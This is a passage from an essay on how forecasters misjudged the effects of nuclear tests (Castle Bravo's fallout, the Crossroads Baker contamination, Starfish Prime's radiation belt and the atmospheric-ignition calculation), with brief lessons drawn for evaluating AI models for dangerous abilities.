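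The *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat, was fishing to the east, just outside the area that the United States had closed to shipping. Its crew had no warning, and American search aircraft had missed the boat. The closed area was a poor guide to safety because its purpose was to keep foreign observers away. The boat reached port on 14 March with its crew ill, and the test was no longer secret.

Aikichi Kuboyama, the radio operator, died in September. Kunkle and Ristvet report that American doctors blamed his treatment, which included at least 73 transfusions of blood and plasma, while the National Security Archive attributes his death to liver ailments that radiation may have made worse. Even if the transfusions killed him, he needed treatment only because of the fallout.

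Representatives of the Marshall Islands petitioned the United Nations in April 1954 to end the tests or, failing that, to secure precautions, safety instruction and compensation. The United States paid Japan $2 million in January 1955 for losses from Bravo and other tests, but Bravo's victims in the Marshall Islands received no payment until the mid-1960s.

### The dispute over blame

Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the press on 31 March 1954 that the wind had shifted south, contrary to predictions. This became the standard explanation, and Wellerstein was still repeating it in 2014. The task force's weather officers objected immediately. Clarkson and Graves wrote that the winds had been essentially as forecast, differing by about 10 degrees at the heights that mattered, though in an unfavorable direction.

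A 10-degree error in wind direction moves the centre of the fallout by about 19 miles at a distance of 110 miles, so the wind did make things worse. But the forecasters' margins could have absorbed a parameter error of that size, whereas the missing cloud top accounted for about 40 miles.

Kunkle and Ristvet have ties to the weapons establishment, but their account of the physical cause is credible. Blaming a change in the wind would have reflected better on the scientists, since it would make the accident bad luck. Later measurements also support their account. When Yankee exploded in May 1954, ships sampled the sea over a large area and found a broad pattern of fallout, as one would expect from a wide cloud top. In 1956, aircraft flew through the clouds of similar explosions and measured 5 to 10 times as much radiation in the top as in the stem.

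Norair Lulejian, an Air Force officer who had studied fallout in Nevada, said after the test that anyone who had scaled up the results of a small ground-level explosion there in 1951 would have seen that the atolls were in the path of the fallout and cancelled the shot. Kunkle and Ristvet reply that Navy scientists had scaled the results of that 1.1-kiloton explosion to the expected yields of the Castle devices months before the test, and the inhabited atolls were well outside the predicted fallout. The atolls were still outside it when scientists repeated the calculation with Bravo's actual yield.

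In a November 1953 report, Lulejian had estimated that lethal fallout from a 10-megaton explosion would reach 30 to 50 miles, less than half the distance to Rongelap. He also believed that most of the radioactivity stayed in the cloud's stem, so he shared the error for which he blamed others. Kunkle and Ristvet treat him unfairly in one respect, though. Graves had remarked that Bravo refuted the theory that stratospheric debris was harmless. They first use this remark to explain the task force's mistake, and later say that the theory was Lulejian's.

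Merril Eisenbud directed the laboratory that monitored fallout on distant islands. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, he told Congress in 1994 that the task force had prepared poorly, ignored the first alarm from Rongerik and refused to keep transport ready for an evacuation. They answer that the Pacific command, not the task force, had refused the transport, and that headquarters initially discounted the alarm rather than ignoring it. The first answer is fair. The second draws a distinction that would have mattered little to the men on Rongerik, and Martin and Rowland's account of the cancelled flight and the reassuring reply supports Eisenbud more than Kunkle and Ristvet admit. Eisenbud's laboratory shared some of the blame, since it had supplied a meter that could not measure dangerous radiation.

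Jonathan Weisgall, a lawyer for the people of Bikini, went further at the same hearing. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, he suggested that officials knew the islanders were in danger, because they had moved their own ships and knew that some of the winds were blowing towards Rongelap. Kunkle and Ristvet call this "insulting nonsense". Their case is strong, because the forecast put the danger to the ships in an area near Bikini, with Rongelap well outside it. The commanders were also at sea within reach of the fallout. Wellerstein, who is far more critical of the test, agrees that no real evidence supports the related charge that the United States exposed the islanders deliberately.

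Kunkle and Ristvet's closeness to their subject matters more on the question of negligence. Most of their evidence comes from the task force's own files, which it kept partly to protect the government against legal claims. They acknowledge that an early plan called for recording the discussions at headquarters, but the official report contains no transcripts. They suggest that the task force may have dropped the plan, or may have left the recordings out because they reflected badly on the commanders.

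Wellerstein judges the episode "utterly avoidable as a radiological disaster", even given the unknowns about the yield and the weather. For Rongelap, this is hard to dispute. The planners could have moved the nearest communities beforehand, as others had in 1946 and 1952, without foreseeing the shape of the cloud. Kwajalein had room for 600 evacuees. Moving only the nearest communities would probably have left people on Utirik, about 300 miles from Bikini, but they received a much smaller dose.

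### Null results and margins

Planners could have tested the trapping belief before they relied on it. After Bravo, scientists took about two months to plan and equip the survey that mapped Yankee's fallout at sea. A similar effort begun after Mike would have been too late to recover that test's debris, but it could have been ready for Bravo sixteen months later. The need for it might also have made planners more careful about the missing 95%. Before treating a null result as reassuring, people should work out how large an effect the search could have missed. The search after Mike could have missed nearly all of the fallout. Evaluators face the same question when they test an AI model for a dangerous ability and do not find it.

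The margins failed for a related reason, since the forecasters had set each one to allow for a doubt they already had, about how long particles fall, how small they are or how far they spread. Protecting Rongelap would have required moving the danger line out another 40 miles, and nobody who accepted the trapping belief had a reason to choose that distance. Enlarging the three margins might eventually have covered the atoll, but only by luck.

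Moving the islanders would have protected them whichever theory of the cloud was right. Such precautions are expensive and usually look wasteful afterwards, as the one at Ujelang did. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent is to limit who can use a new model until there is more evidence about it. Limiting access also reduces the harm from dangers the evaluators have not thought of.

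## Contaminated ships in 1946 and damaged satellites in 1962

In July 1946, eight years before Bravo and at the same atoll, a task force under Admiral William Blandy staged Operation Crossroads, two tests to learn what nuclear weapons do to warships. The second test, Baker, was an underwater explosion. Unlike the forecasters of Bravo's fallout, who were wrong about where the danger lay, scientists correctly predicted Baker's main danger, but the Navy was still unprepared for it.

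### The warnings before Baker

In the autumn of 1945, weapons experts from the Manhattan Project advised against exploding a nuclear bomb under water. According to documents in the National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016), they objected because they expected about half of the radioactive products to end up in the sea near the explosion and a radioactive spray to contaminate a large area.

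Henry Newson, a group leader at Los Alamos, warned the laboratory's director that the water near a surface explosion would be "a witch's brew", and that there would probably be enough plutonium near the surface to poison the entire US armed forces at their wartime peak. He expected the other planned tests to be less bad. William Penney, a prominent member of the British team at Los Alamos, predicted that an underwater explosion would raise a column of water about 8,000 feet high. Its collapse, he wrote, "will certainly cover many ships with water and contaminate them".

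The task force's radiological safety section predicted "extremely serious" conditions if the radioactive column rose no higher than 10,000 feet, according to IEER's *Irradiation of Personnel During Operation Crossroads* (1983). The section added that the target ships might then stay dangerous for a period nobody could determine.

Baker exploded on 25 July with a yield of about 23 kilotons and threw roughly a million tons of water into the air. The column reached about 5,500 feet by one official account, and *Operation Crossroads*, a summary of the fallout data, puts the top of the cloud at 7,600 feet. Both heights are well below the safety section's figure of 10,000 feet. The summary attributes the contamination mainly to radioactive rain from the cloud, reinforced by the mist that spread from the base of the column. Penney was therefore right about the result, but only partly about how it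 would happen.

Nine ships eventually sank, but the radioactivity disabled many more. Four days after the explosion, inspection parties still could not spend any useful time at the centre of the target area. All the pigs aboard the target ships died within a month.

### Why the Navy tried to clean the ships

Planners acted on part of the warning. Beforehand, a conference at the Navy's Bureau of Ships ordered crews not to distil drinking water from the lagoon after the tests until safety staff had approved it. But the task force treated cleaning the surviving ships as a routine job that would make them usable again. Colonel Betts, an observer for the Manhattan Project, wrote in *Memo to Brigadier General Nichols* (1946) that the Navy considered contamination the toughest part of the test and had "no idea it would be such a problem".

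The Navy had been warned that radioactivity would spread, but the warnings were little help in planning the clean-up. According to the National Security Archive, the intensity of the radioactivity surprised the task force. An officer scheduling a clean-up needs to know how many minutes a sailor can safely spend on deck and how much radioactivity a wash will remove. Blandy's staff had no number comparable to the upper bound in megatons that Ogle had at Bikini eight years later, which he could convert into a safe distance for aircraft.

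The warnings also came from people with little stake in the operation. Newson was writing to his own director. Kunkle and Ristvet report that weapons designers at Los Alamos had limited interest in what they called "those Navy tests", because the tests used existing bombs and would reveal little about design. The Navy, by contrast, had a reason to hope for good news, since Army airmen were arguing that nuclear weapons had made fleets obsolete. A Navy publicity officer who reviewed the press coverage before the tests listed the public's criticisms and drafted talking points in reply. The criticisms included radioactive risk to personnel, tidal waves and cruelty to animals.

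The first test, Able, may have added to the Navy's confidence. The bomb exploded in the air, and although its initial flash of radiation would have killed crews within a mile, it left little lasting radioactivity on the ships.

Cleaning began within days of Baker. Betts reported that the first wash usually halved a ship's radioactivity and that further washes did very little. Crews had to scrub the ships by hand, but many ships were still too radioactive for anyone to stay aboard long enough to finish the job. On the battleship *New York* and the cruiser *Pensacola*, essential workers could spend no more than half an hour below decks. Divers sent to inspect the hulls used up their daily radiation allowance before they got much done.

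Stafford Warren, the task force's adviser on radiation safety, was hopeful at first and told his wife the cleaning would be finished by 14 August, but by 7 August he wanted it stopped. He reported that the most important ships had many lethal doses of radioactive material lodged in crevices and that few of his instruments were still reliable. On the cruiser *Salt Lake City*, four of the six men monitoring radiation had been overexposed.

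Blandy at first agreed only to slow the cleanup. He needed ten of the ships as targets for a third test, and Betts wrote on 9 August that he insisted on continuing "no matter how long it may take". Blandy and his officers found it hard to accept that a deck that looked clean could be dangerous. Warren kept pressing him, and on about 10 August Blandy ordered a halt, though he still hoped to clean the ten ships when it was safe. The Joint Chiefs of Staff soon postponed the third test indefinitely, mainly because it would have interrupted work at Los Alamos.

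It is unclear how much harm the clean-up did. Later studies suggested that Warren had overestimated the danger, and he had only indirect evidence of plutonium on the ships. But one of his monitors, William Myers, pointed out that instruments with low sensitivity to beta radiation would have missed some of the men's exposure. Myers did not think that anyone had suffered permanent injury, but nobody seriously tried to trace the men who had breathed in or swallowed radioactive material. IEER calls the operation grossly negligent. The safety section had predicted the conditions under which thousands of men then went to work, which supports at least part of that charge.

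### What scientists expected of Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962, in a test called Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton device 250 miles above Johnston Island in the Pacific. The explosion was too high to cause blast damage or immediate fallout on the ground. The main concern beforehand was its effect on the radiation belts, zones in which the Earth's magnetic field traps fast electrons and protons. The physicist James Van Allen had discovered the natural belts in 1958.

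In May 1962 President Kennedy answered public concern by citing Van Allen's assurance that the test would not affect the natural belt. In *The Man-Made Radiation Belts*, written soon after the debate, Wilmot Hess of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center recalled that some European scientists had predicted the explosion would seriously damage the belt by shaking many of its particles loose. Most of the American physicists who worked on the subject, he wrote, expected no important change to the natural particles and thought the main effect would be to add new electrons.

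The Americans appear to have been right on the question the two sides were debating. Satellite measurements showed only a modest change in the natural protons, at low altitude, and Hess could not see how Starfish could have dislodged more than a few per cent of the natural belt. Nobody could check the natural electrons, because those from the explosion swamped them.

The mistake concerned the electrons that the explosion produced. A nuclear explosion scatters fragments of split uranium or plutonium atoms, which give off fast electrons as they decay. An electron that enters the Earth's magnetic field spirals around a field line and bounces between its northern and southern ends about once a second. It also drifts eastward, circling the planet in about an hour. Electrons released in one place therefore spread into a shell around the Earth within hours.

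Hess wrote that the formation of such a shell was "no surprise", but according to Hoerlin (1976), in *United States High-Altitude Test Experiences*, a review written at Los Alamos, nobody expected the belt to be so intense or long-lasting, or to damage satellites. At the belt's peak intensity, about a billion electrons passed through each square centimetre every second. Hoerlin cites one estimate that 15% of the trapped electrons remained after five and a half months and 10% after a year.

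Neither Hess nor Hoerlin cites a numerical forecast of the new belt's intensity, so the size of the mistake is hard to measure. Stassinopoulos (2015) comes closest to giving a figure, writing in *The STARFISH Exo-atmospheric, High-altitude Nuclear Weapons Test* that Telstar, a communications satellite launched the day after the explosion, received an estimated 100 times the expected dose.

Scientists disagreed about how many electrons the belt held, even with satellites measuring it. Totals based on Telstar's readings were about ten times those based on readings from Injun, a research satellite. Telstar's detector picked up many low-energy electrons at high altitude that Injun's mostly missed, and analysts wrongly assumed that electrons everywhere had the energies typical of fresh fission fragments. Bell Laboratories scientists said in September 1962 that more than half of the explosion's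 electrons had been trapped, but Hoerlin puts the share at about 5%.

### Why the Argus tests gave too little warning

Physicists had made artificial radiation belts before. In 1957 Nicholas Christofilos, who was trying to confine hot fusion fuel with magnetic fields, suggested that the Earth's magnetic field could trap electrons from a nuclear explosion. The Defense Department tested this over the South Atlantic in 1958 with three small nuclear explosions called Argus, and Van Allen observed the resulting belts with instruments on the satellite Explorer IV. The satellite's records also show faint belts from Teak, a much larger test that year at a lower altitude.

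The table uses Hoerlin's figures. The share trapped is the part of the electrons released by the explosion that stayed in the magnetic field.

| Test | Yield | Altitude (miles) | Share trapped | Duration of belt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argus (three shots), 1958 | 1 to 2 kilotons each | about 125, 150 and 335 | 2% to 27% | several weeks |
| Teak, 1958 | megaton range | 48 | about one in ten million | several days |
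| Starfish Prime, 1962 | 1.4 megatons | 250 | about 5% | years |

A forecaster who applied the share from Argus to an explosion roughly a thousand times as large would have predicted between two-fifths and five times the true number of trapped electrons, a respectable result for such a crude method. Using Teak's share would have given a number about 500,000 times too low. Teak was closer to Starfish in yield, but Argus was closer in altitude, which was what mattered for this prediction.

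This is much easier to see now than it was in 1962. The original Argus papers gave only particle count rates, and the analysts who later worked out the share of particles trapped advised caution in using their figure. Argus had gone from approval to its first explosion in just four months. Nawrocki complained in 1961 that it was "poorly conceived and instrumented", and Hoerlin, who defends the high-altitude tests in general, agrees about the instruments. How electrons from Starfish got into the belt was also unclear until cameras recorded jets of debris crossing the magnetic field lines, up to 1,200 miles above the Earth.

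Even with a good estimate of the number of electrons, forecasters would not have known how long the belt would last. The Argus electrons were trapped on field lines that cross the equator about 2,800 to 4,800 miles up. The densest part of the Starfish belt was lower, at about 800 to 1,600 miles. Electrons near the top of the Argus range survive for about a week, while those in the Starfish belt can last a year or more. Collisions with the thin upper air explain the slow losses lower down, but some other process removes electrons far faster higher up. Hess thought this process was probably magnetic disturbance but had no numerical explanation for it. Before the 1962 explosions, physicists could estimate electron lifetimes only indirectly, and their estimates varied widely.

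The Argus belts were therefore short-lived because of where their electrons had gone, and anyone who assumed that artificial belts in general would fade as quickly was making a structural error. Raising the expected number of electrons, even tenfold, would not have changed the predicted lifetime from weeks to years. The small tests had also done no harm. Hoerlin knew of no complaints about the effects of Argus, whose belts were a thousand to ten thousand times less intense than the one Starfish made. Unlike the search after Mike, which misled planners because it missed the fallout, Argus did reveal the effect, but at a strength and in a place where it looked harmless.

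AI developers who test a small model to forecast a larger one can run into the same difficulty. If the small model shows a weak form of a dangerous ability, they know the ability exists but still have to find out what determines its strength. Running more small tests under varied conditions would help with that more than carefully repeating one small test. Los Alamos had planned a low-yield test at 800 miles, called Uracca, but it was to come after Starfish.

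### How many satellites Starfish disabled

Solar cells lose power as radiation damages them. A satellite of ordinary design would malfunction once its cells fell to about 80% of their intended output, and Hess calculated that the new belt would reduce the cells on Ariel, a joint American and British satellite, to that level in about a week. Ariel failed at about that time. The table combines Hess's account with Hoerlin's.

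| Satellite | After the explosion on 9 July 1962 |
|---|---|
| Ariel | worked only intermittently after 13 July |
| Transit 4B | stopped transmitting on 2 August |
| TRAAC | stopped transmitting in mid-August |
| Cosmos V (Soviet) | collected radiation data over four months |
| Injun I | worked until December |
| Telstar | developed faults, but transmitted until February 1963 |

Hess and Hoerlin both count the first three as casualties of Starfish. Elsewhere Hoerlin says "two or three", perhaps because he could not find Transit 4B in a supposedly complete list of satellites. Stassinopoulos, also of the Goddard center, counts seven satellites lost within months, mainly because of solar cell damage.

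The counts differ mostly because the writers define a loss differently. The lower count covers satellites that were already in orbit and lost power within about five weeks, and a graph of their solar cell output shows a sudden drop on the day of the explosion. The higher count includes later failures. Stassinopoulos names only Telstar, and even if he means all six satellites in the table, one is still unaccounted for.

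The case for including Telstar is reasonable but weaker than the case for the first three. Engineers exposed a replica of its electronics to radiation and used what they learned to switch the satellite to backup circuits by remote command, which suggests that radiation was the cause. But three Soviet explosions in October and November 1962 created more radiation belts, so some of Telstar's dose came from them. Stassinopoulos also calls Telstar the first satellite lost to its accumulated dose, although three others had stopped working months earlier. He may mean the first lost through its electronics. His figure for the electrons released is more than a hundred times Hoerlin's figure for everything the explosion produced. This is another reason to treat the documented three as a minimum and seven as a less certain total.

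Telstar and Injun I lasted longer because Telstar had a more radiation-resistant type of solar cell and Injun I could tolerate a larger loss of power. Their designers had not foreseen Starfish, but the spare capacity they had built in still helped.

No astronaut was harmed. Hess reported a calculated dose of about 1 roentgen for a six-orbit flight a week after the explosion, and the dose on the next American flight was well below that. He also warned that large explosions could create a belt a thousand times more intense, which would close large regions of space to human flight for a long time.

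### Electrical failures in Hawaii

Starfish also sent a pulse of radio energy across the Pacific. Gamma rays from the explosion knocked electrons loose from air molecules 12 to 25 miles above the ground. The Earth's magnetic field deflected them, producing a very large, brief electric current that radiated like an antenna. Such a pulse lasts less than a millionth of a second, but it can create electric fields of more than 10,000 volts per metre at the surface.

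In Hawaii, about 700 miles away, the pulse knocked out strings of street lights on Oahu. According to John Malik, who wrote on the subject for Hoerlin's review, it also damaged some radio receivers and instruments for studying the upper atmosphere, and it probably disabled a microwave relay station on Kauai. But there was no apparent rise in radio or television repairs, and the telephone system had no problems apart from the microwave link.

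Malik does not mention anyone predicting these failures. The earlier tests would have been a poor guide, since Teak and Orange, two 1958 explosions above the same island, were both more powerful than Starfish and caused no such outages. They did black out radio communication across the Pacific for days, so planners in 1962 could expect trouble with radio signals, though Starfish disrupted them less than Teak had. The planners had no similar experience of damage to equipment on the ground.

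### Objections before and after Starfish

Sir Bernard Lovell, who ran the Jodrell Bank radio observatory in England, objected in a speech in May 1962. He asked the United States to carry out such projects only by international agreement, in line with a resolution the International Astronomical Union had recently passed. Otherwise, he said, the country might start a chain of events leading to "the destruction of astronomy on Earth". Editorials in *Nature* expressed similar views.

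The United States announced the yield, altitude and time of the explosion in advance, which helped scientists elsewhere observe it. The test went ahead two months after Lovell's speech, without the agreement he had wanted. When he published the speech, he added a note that the explosion had "enormously confused" the study of the natural radiation belts.

Lovell was right that the test would interfere with research, but he did not predict that satellites would fail. If officials had treated his objection and the European forecasts as a technical warning, they would have looked for damage to the natural belt and probably concluded, correctly, that it would be slight.

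Officials took objections more seriously once satellites had failed. James Webb, the head of NASA, persuaded the president's science adviser to restrict later tests to lower altitudes, and reportedly went to Kennedy as well. This led to the cancellation of Uracca. Hoerlin calls the reaction "highly emotional" and says Uracca would have added less than 1% to the artificial belts, but his figure rests on later knowledge. When Webb made his case, the estimate by scientists at Bell of the share of electrons trapped was still ten times too high, and the experts who might have reassured him had just made badly wrong predictions.

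### A warning not used and a consensus that failed

More research would have done little to protect the men at Bikini in 1946, since scientists had already described the danger. The Navy needed someone with authority over the clean-up to ask, before the test, what would happen to the crews if the column stayed below 10,000 feet. Before Starfish, better communication between scientists and officials would probably have changed nothing, because Kennedy had consulted the right expert and reported the view of most specialists. Their forecast for the natural belt was sound, but it drew attention away from the electrons the explosion would add, whose number and lifetime they had no reliable way to predict. A smaller explosion at a similar place in the magnetic field would have done more to protect the satellites than consulting another expert.

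Both stories are clearer in hindsight than they were to the people involved. The files that contain Newson's memo also record fears of tidal waves and Robert Oppenheimer's concern that the bomb might fail to explode properly, and neither came true. The European scientists who expected Starfish to wreck the natural belt were also wrong. Blandy would have had to pick out the one correct warning before the test, without a historian's knowledge of the accident.

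For the same reason, these cases cannot show how often a warning like Newson's is right, or how often a consensus like the one before Starfish is wrong. Historians have little reason to search the archives for people who doubted a test that went as predicted. The documents also cannot prove that Blandy would have changed his plans if Newson had written to him directly. He resisted Warren's advice for days, even with the contaminated ships in front of him.

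## Atmospheric ignition: a calculation that ruled out a catastrophe

The most extreme fear about nuclear weapons was that one explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Because a test could itself cause this catastrophe, physicists had to rely on calculation, and they correctly concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite.

### Teller's question and the first answers

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how a nuclear bomb might work, and Edward Teller asked what such an explosion would do to the air. Hans Bethe, who attended and later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled in a 1991 interview that the question "caused great excitement" (Horgan, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

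Teller was worried about fusion, in which atomic nuclei collide, join or rearrange, and release energy. Air is mostly nitrogen, and at enormous temperatures nitrogen nuclei can hit each other hard enough to react this way. If the reaction heated the surrounding air to the same temperature, it might spread around the world.

Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of Los Alamos, took the problem by train to Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) report in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the two men talked at Compton's lakeside holiday home in Michigan and decided they needed further experiments to confirm that the air was safe. Meanwhile, Bethe estimated how often nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". He remembered convincing Teller quickly, and Oppenheimer as soon as Oppenheimer returned.

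Teller returned to the question at Los Alamos with Emil Konopinski and a few others. In an interview recorded by Web of Stories, an archive of spoken memoirs, he called their estimates very thorough but described the assurance they gave as "one in a million". He said later measurements and calculations improved it to "one in many trillions".

Before the first nuclear test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945, the physicists had Bethe's estimate and the Los Alamos calculations, which probably included an unpublished 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller. They had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and Wiescher and Langanke conclude that nobody could yet call ignition impossible. The fullest surviving argument, report LA-602 by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the test. It probably resembles the wartime reasoning, but there is no proof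 that anyone had worked out all of it before Trinity.

Some people at the test were more confident than others. Bethe said he was completely certain the atmosphere would not ignite, and worried only that the bomb might fizzle. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would burn. James Conant, a senior administrator of the bomb project, wrote that the flash was so long and bright that he thought for an instant the atmosphere had ignited. Three months later Teller told Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make its risk look small.

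### The argument in report LA-602

The question came up again in March 1946, before the Crossroads tests, when Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, warned Bethe that an underwater explosion might start fusion in the sea. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he objected that even the best mind could not imagine everything that might happen in such new territory, which is a fear of structural error. His letter may have prompted Konopinski, Marvin and Teller to write their report, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

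LA-602 compares the rates at which a region of very hot air gains and loses energy. If the region gains energy faster than it loses it, it can heat its surroundings and the burning spreads; otherwise it cools and the burning stops. The gain comes from fusion, chiefly of nitrogen, because oxygen and the other main gases are more stable. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which have broken free of their atoms at these temperatures and give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them. These X-rays pass through the air, so they carry energy away without heating more nitrogen.

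Konopinski, Marvin and Teller argued that the air would cool even if a fireball were large enough to trap its own X-rays, because at the fireball's temperature the trapped radiation would absorb far more energy than fusion could supply.

Because no fusion rate had been measured, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever there was uncertainty. It assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide with enough energy to touch, that every fusion releases as much energy as the most energetic reaction considered at all common, and that all this energy stays where it can do the most harm. Even under these assumptions, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature.

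They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. It is in the thousands at lower temperatures but shrinks as the air gets hotter, which they found disquieting. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a 2026 online essay that works through the report, gives the factor's lowest value as 1.6.

The small factor of 1.6 applies only to air at about a hundred billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke say that nuclear explosions heat the air to a few million degrees. For ignition, the hot region would also need a radius of at least 57 metres, because the fast particles from fusion would escape a smaller region and carry their energy away. According to the online essay, heating that much air would have taken a bomb about a hundred million times as powerful as Trinity. In a larger region, X-rays would remove more energy by colliding with hot electrons on their way out.

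The argument therefore does not depend on any one number. Even if the safety factor had been below 1, a bomb could not have heated enough air to start the reaction. Even with a far more powerful bomb, the air would still have lost energy faster than it gained it.

In their abstract, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller say that the extra losses in a large region "will make a chain reaction in air impossible". They are more cautious in their conclusion, where they call it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread but concede a remote chance that "some other less simple mode of burning" could sustain itself in the air. They end by saying that the argument is complex and that "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations makes further work on the subject highly desirable".

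Those two admissions concern different kinds of error. Because experiments were missing, the calculation might have contained parameter errors, which its exaggerated assumptions were designed to cover. Overlooking another mode of burning would have been a structural error, which no exaggeration of the nitrogen reaction could have covered.

### Later measurements and calculations

Alexander Zucker and Harry Reynolds made the missing measurement in the early 1950s. According to Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant where they worked, a new particle accelerator for nitrogen took about nine months to design, build and install. Zucker and Reynolds found that fusion was too rare to make ignition a credible threat. Wiescher and Langanke say that it was rarer than LA-602 had assumed, and that nobody told the experimenters directly why the government wanted the data. Y-12, however, says that Zucker worked on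 the ignition question from the start. If Wiescher and Langanke are right, the secrecy had one advantage, because experimenters who do not know which result would be reassuring are less likely to favour it.

Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the fear in 1975 with an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and the government asked the Livermore laboratory to look again. Batzel (1975), the laboratory's director, replied in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* that ignition was "completely impossible". His staff had recalculated the problem with modern methods. They assumed a 375-megaton explosion, 25 times the yield of Bravo, and raised most of the reaction rates to between 10 and 1,000 times their measured values. The reactions in the air died out after adding less than 2.5% to the explosion's energy. A similar calculation for the sea, with over 100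 times its real concentration of heavy hydrogen, also produced no spreading reaction.

He also pointed out that some stars contain hot nitrogen that has had billions of years to react, and astronomers have never seen it burn unusually fast. This evidence does more to answer Bridgman's objection than another calculation could, because astronomers could see the effects of an unexpectedly fast nitrogen reaction even if no physicist had thought of it.

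For 26 years, most scientists outside the weapons programme could not examine the full argument in LA-602, although Bethe had published an article on the question in March 1946. Wiescher and Langanke say that the government declassified the report in 1979, but Batzel's 1975 letter already lists it as declassified in February 1973, so the earlier date must be right.

Wiescher and Langanke point out that neutrons from nuclear explosions turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, and that its concentration in the atmosphere had doubled by the 1960s. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller left this effect out, though it did not affect whether the air would burn. The physicists who correctly predicted that Starfish would barely disturb the natural radiation belt likewise answered the question they had asked but missed a different effect.

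In *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (Advanced Science News, 2024), Wiescher says that people in the early test programme did not know how reliable their assumptions were, and that in hindsight these were "pretty good". Bethe's recollections leave out most of that uncertainty. In 1976 he wrote that there had never been any possibility of ignition. He was right about the air, but the evidence available in 1945 was much weaker than what he had thirty years later.

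### The "three in a million" figure

Many accounts say that the physicists went ahead after calculating a three in a million chance of destroying the world, a figure that comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to Buck's article, as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had proved to be more than about three in a million, but "Calculation proved the figures slightly less".

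Buck's article gives the figure as a limit and puts the calculated risk just below it, but Dudley repeated only the risk. Bethe replied in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". In 1991 Bethe added that Compton had never seen his calculations, or Konopinski's much better ones, and so had kept worrying.

AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* sides with Buck on the limit. Compton lived for three years after the article appeared and never disputed it, so AI Impacts thinks he probably did consider a risk of that size acceptable. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk equaled about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton's silence is weak evidence, though, because people often fail to correct magazine articles and he may have seen little to gain from reopening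 the subject. Bethe's memory was not perfect either, since he placed the interview in about 1947.

Buck's account of a computed probability is hard to believe given the surviving calculation. LA-602 compares rates of energy gain and loss, which does not produce a probability. To get one, someone would have had to judge how likely the physicists were to be wrong. Teller's "one in a million" reads like such a judgement, and Compton may have meant something similar. If so, Bethe was right that Compton's number did not describe the air, but it could still have expressed how much Compton trusted the reasoning.

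Later writers have also changed the figure. Horgan gives one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper on supervising advanced AI from the physicist Max Tegmark's group, calls the story apocryphal and puts the estimate at less than three in 100,000.

| Account | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Buck, after interviewing Compton, 1959 | slightly under 3 in 1,000,000 | calculated risk, just below Compton's limit |
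| Dudley, 1975 | slightly under 3 in 1,000,000 | risk, repeated from Buck |
| Bethe, 1976 | none | ignition is impossible |
| Teller, in Web of Stories | 1 in 1,000,000 | assurance from the wartime estimates |
| Horgan | slightly under 1 in 3,000,000 | Buck's figure, misquoted |
| *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* | under 3 in 100,000 | estimate attributed to Compton and colleagues |

The last two differ by a factor of 90, though both refer to the same story. Other details have changed too. In 2026 Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on a petition about AI that the Manhattan Project had thought it might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere but ran its test anyway. The online essay on LA-602 answers that the danger concerned nitrogen, and that Los Alamos had dealt with it before the test. Zhao's version makes it sound as if the scientists gambled, when they had checked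 the risk, but the essay also makes the matter sound more settled in 1945 than it was.

### How a flaw in the argument changes the risk

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord observes that physicists got one of two major thermonuclear calculations right and the other, the estimate of Bravo's yield, wrong. Two cases are too few to give an error rate, and these two were not equally difficult. Bravo's designers needed a yield close to the truth, whereas LA-602 only had to show that losses exceeded gains and could exaggerate every doubtful number in the dangerous direction. Still, the comparison is a reminder that able physicists at the same laboratory, working on related questions, could be confidently wrong.

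Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this worry into a formula. When a scientist calculates that a disaster has a probability of one in a billion, that is its probability if the argument is sound. The argument may contain a mistake, and the chance of a mistake is often much greater than one in a billion. With X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound, the full probability is:

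P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first part of the total risk is the calculated risk multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of a flaw. For example, a report on atmospheric ignition might give a risk of 3 in a million. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw, and the risk would be 1 in 100 in that case, the first part is just under 3 in a million and the second is 10 in a million. More than three-quarters of the total, about 13 in a million, comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

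Ord and colleagues offer some evidence for a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw. They cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 1 and 10 papers per 1,000 if all journals faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from two leading journals contained errors.

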